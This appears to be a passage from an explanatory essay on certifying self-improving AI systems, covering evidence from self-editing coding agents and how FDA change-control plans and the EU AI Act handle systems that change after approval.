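A certificate for a checkpoint supports only the claim that one update was an improvement. The next update could undo the gain, so claims about later versions require further tests as the system changes. Claims about the update mechanism itself arise only for systems that revise their own update rule.

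Higher scores after self-editing are easy to misread as evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself. Pu and colleagues cite SICA, a coding agent that edited itself 15 times and went from solving 17% of a set of 50 software problems to solving 53% at its peak. That experiment can't show that SICA became better at making edits, because it had no comparison in which the original agent made them all. Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which outperformed a version whose original agent made every modification. Comparisons also need equal resources. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the advantage of self-revising agents over simple search could disappear once both had comparable feedback and computing budgets.

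### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same choice between approving each version and approving a procedure for making new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only locked algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed later changes separately. Feng and colleagues describe the alternative the agency proposed in 2019, in which a manufacturer would list the changes it expected to make and submit a protocol for checking them. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer could release changes without another review if they followed the protocol. The proposal did not specify which tests the protocol should use, and Feng and colleagues designed their approval policies to fill that gap.

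Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks.

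The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine and employment. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

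Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use, or to its performance, doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it for the first assessment. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages, later than the Act itself.

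A change that can be described clearly, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, is easier to plan in advance. Nobody can list the weight changes that an online learner will make, so its provider would have to describe the update rule, its limits, and the performance that every version must maintain. If the plan only requires each version to match the model assessed at the start, the system could improve for a year, lose the whole gain in a week, and still comply. If it only requires each version to be nearly as good as the last, small losses can add up over many updates, a problem known as bio-creep.
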